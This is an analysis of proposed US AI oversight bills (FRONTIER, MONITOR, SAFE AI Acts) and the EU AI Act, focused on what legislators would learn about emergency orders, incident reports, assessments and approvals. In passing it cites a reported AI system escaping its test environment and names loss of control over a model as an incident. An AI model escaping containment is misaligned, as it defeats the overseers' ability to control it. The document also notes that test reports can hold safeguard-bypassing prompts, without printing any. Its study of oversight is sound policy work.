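Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft AI bill in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on July 23 with four cosponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since released a revised version. Obernolte is not formally on it, though Trahan says the two are still talking (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

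Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the Senate on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Its sponsors, two House Democrats and a Utah Republican, published an outline in November and asked for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

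| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 4, 2026 | Introduced in the House, since revised | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Approval needed before release | No | Yes | No license, but models must meet government standards |
| Who tests the models | Private organizations that the government licenses | Private organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
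| Power to stop a model | Emergency order | Refusal of approval | Block on release, emergency order |

The SAFE AI Act would also let the Commerce Department's AI testing center limit how fast a company's models may improve. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Hashim and colleagues compare the three regulators' powers but not their duties to Congress. In their announcement, the SAFE sponsors promise incident reporting and more transparency from companies but do not mention reports to Congress. The FRONTIER Act does provide for such reports. The clauses described here come from the July bill, and Trahan's revision may have changed them.

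### Emergency orders

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company could release a model without prior approval. Large developers would have to register and publish a safety framework. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed private organization to assess them at least every six months.

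The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals.

Within three days of issuing either kind of order, the Secretary would have to send a copy, with the reasons and any technical assessment, to four committees: Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce, and the Judiciary committee of each chamber. The Secretary would also tell the committees within seven days when an order ended, and report to them on all orders twice a year. The documents would have to be unclassified as far as practicable but could have a classified annex. The intelligence committees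 would not receive them, although the annex would probably draw on intelligence reports.

A three-day deadline is short compared with those in most of the reporting rules Congress relies on now. If the government had used this power to restrict Anthropic's models on June 12, 2026, the four committees would have received the order by June 15 and, by July 7, notice that it had ended.

The bill makes these orders the "exclusive means" by which any official, including the President, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still restrict a model by giving a different reason. For example, they could argue that export law lets them decide which foreigners may use it, and send another private letter that no committee has to receive.

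The Secretary must publish final orders and explain anything left out, but need not publish provisional orders. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days without publicly explaining why.

### Incidents and test reports

Congress would learn much less about what goes wrong inside the companies. Developers would have 72 hours to tell a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security about a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. Starting by January 1, 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents. The report would have to leave out anything that would compromise a trade secret, a company's cybersecurity or national security. An incident on January 2, 2028 might not appear in a report until the following January, when it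 would be included only as part of a total.

State attorneys general would have more access than Congress, because any of them could opt in to receive the incident reports themselves. The attorney general of Massachusetts, for example, could read a report that Trahan, a member of Congress from that state, would have no right to see.

Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and cosponsor of the bill, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that an AI system's recent escape from its test environment "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Under the bill, the report on that incident would have gone confidentially to the Commerce Department, and Congress would later have received an anonymous entry.

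The full report of a private assessment goes to the Under Secretary, and within 30 days the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General or a participating state can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction that looks too broad, but a congressional committee has no such right. The bill exempts assessments from the Freedom of Information Act and has no equivalent of the chip-export clause that entitles a committee's chair or ranking member to the files.

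The most urgent reports would be the hardest for Congress to see. An assessor that decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds must tell the Under Secretary and the company within seven days, but only the regular assessments have to be published. An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the four committees hear about it only if the Secretary issues an order. The twice-yearly report does not have to cover referrals on which the Secretary took no action. Congress would then be in the same position as with Megaspeed, when officials did not act and no reporting duty applied. Requiring the twice-yearly report to give the number of referrals and what the Secretary did about each would fix this.

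### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

The July bill would also weaken one of Congress's checks on BIS. The Senate confirms the head of BIS, but the Commerce Secretary alone would appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office. Without a confirmation hearing, senators would lose their best chance to get promises about reporting before the official starts the job.

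The bill does not mention an inspector general, but the Commerce Department's inspector general could investigate the new office under general law. If the inspector general reports a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem to the Secretary, the Secretary must pass the report to Congress within seven days. The Government Accountability Office would report every year, but only on the market for private assessors.

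The June draft had a section on whistleblowers, but the sponsors dropped it in July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* says that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That is slightly too strong, because any member of the public, including an employee, could report a safety incident in confidence. But the channel is only for incidents, not for violations in general, and the bill would not stop a company from firing an employee who used it.

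The Under Secretary must review every incident report from a developer but "may" review those from the public. The yearly report to Congress covers only the incidents that the Under Secretary has reviewed, so it would not count an employee's warning that the office did not review.

Federal employees have better protection than the staff of a private assessor because a 1912 law guarantees their right to give information to Congress. The government evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could therefore take a concern to a committee more safely, although they would still have to protect trade secrets and classified information.

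### One approval under the MONITOR Act

The MONITOR Act would raise the same question as chip licenses about what Congress is told, because officials would approve individual products and could attach conditions. Suppose it becomes law without a duty to notify Congress of each approval, and a company applies to release a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. The regulator approves the model on two secret conditions: only vetted customers may use the hacking features, and the company must fix a weakness in its safeguards within 60 days.

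| Date in 2028 | What happens | What a committee would know |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The company applies | Nothing, unless the company announces it |
| May 1 | The regulator approves the model | That the regulator approved it, because the model is on sale |
| May 15 | The committee's chair asks for the file | Whatever the department agrees to hand over |
| June 30 | The company misses the deadline for the fix | Nothing, unless someone tells the committee |

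The chair's request on May 15 would rest on Congress's general power to investigate, because the right to license files under ECRA covers only export records. The department could not cite the Freedom of Information Act as a reason to refuse, since that act does not authorize withholding information from Congress. Trade secrecy would also be a weak reason to refuse. In *Ashland Oil v. FTC* (1976), a federal appeals court let an agency give a company's confidential data on gas reserves to a House subcommittee despite the company's objection. But the department would have no deadline to respond, and if it stalled, the committee would need a subpoena.

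The ranking member could not issue a subpoena. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House Oversight Committee, or any five of its Senate counterpart, request information from an agency, though it is unclear whether courts will enforce the law. The Supreme Court agreed in 2023 to hear a case on the question, but the members withdrew their suit before it ruled.

If the committee did get the file, it could publish the conditions without the formal determination needed for a chip license, unless the MONITOR Act copied ECRA's rule on publication. Officials would know that and would probably hand over less.

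If a notice clause like the FRONTIER Act's covered approvals as well as emergency orders, the committees would receive the conditions of an approval by May 4. They could then ask on July 1 whether the company had fixed the weakness.

### The European Union

The EU already regulates such models without requiring companies to get them approved. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring companies to adopt and publish safety frameworks. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets officials demand more. Companies that make general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the European Commission on request. Those with the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.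 It can also test a model itself, require a company to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or order it off the market.

Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and ongoing investigations. It makes allowances for authorities that need to exchange information or issue warnings, but not for the European Parliament. By contrast, ECRA's confidentiality clause expressly does not apply to Congress.

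The information Parliament itself is entitled to is general and slow to arrive. The Commission must report to it by August 2028 on how well its AI Office, which enforces these rules, is working. It must report on the whole act by August 2029, and every four years after that. The Commission also publishes a list of the most powerful models. If it privately required a company to hold back a model in the autumn of 2026, the act would not require it to tell Parliament.

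Members can put questions to the Commission, and a 2010 agreement between the two institutions set out how committee chairs could request confidential documents. Parliament has more say over the rules than over individual cases. If the Commission wants to change the computing-power threshold for the stricter duties, Parliament has three months to block the change by objecting.

### Security flaws and trade secrets

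The argument for secrecy is stronger for AI models than for chips, because a test report can be dangerous. It may include the exact wording that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, or unfixed flaws the model has found in other companies' software. It may also show which steps in making a biological weapon the model explains well. Publishing the test questions would let companies train their models to pass them, making later tests less informative. Rivals can also learn from detailed results which training methods work. Companies that expect their results to leak may test less thoroughly.

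However, all these problems come from the details, and a committee mostly needs the conclusions. It could learn that a model failed a test of its safeguards, that the regulator approved it anyway and that the company has 60 days to fix it, without seeing the wording that beat the safeguards. Disclosing the details also becomes less dangerous once the company fixes the flaw. Software security researchers commonly give companies 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a regulator could do the same. That would not work for a model whose weights are public, since nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

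The main argument for disclosure is that an approval affects everyone who uses a model or lives with the consequences. In September 2026 a coalition of groups including Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the most advanced models can do (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). Secret conditions make this worse, because customers can't report a breach of a condition they have never heard of. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote in September that monitors inside AI companies should "evaluate the risks, report them and ensure transparency". That leaves open whether the monitors would report to the regulator, to Congress or to the public.

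Drug approval is a useful precedent because it also involves commercially valuable test results. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its review file within 30 days, without the trade secrets. Officials commit a crime if they reveal those secrets, but the ban does not authorize withholding them from a congressional committee with jurisdiction. A regulator of AI models could follow the same rules, with extra time before it publishes security flaws that the company has not yet fixed.
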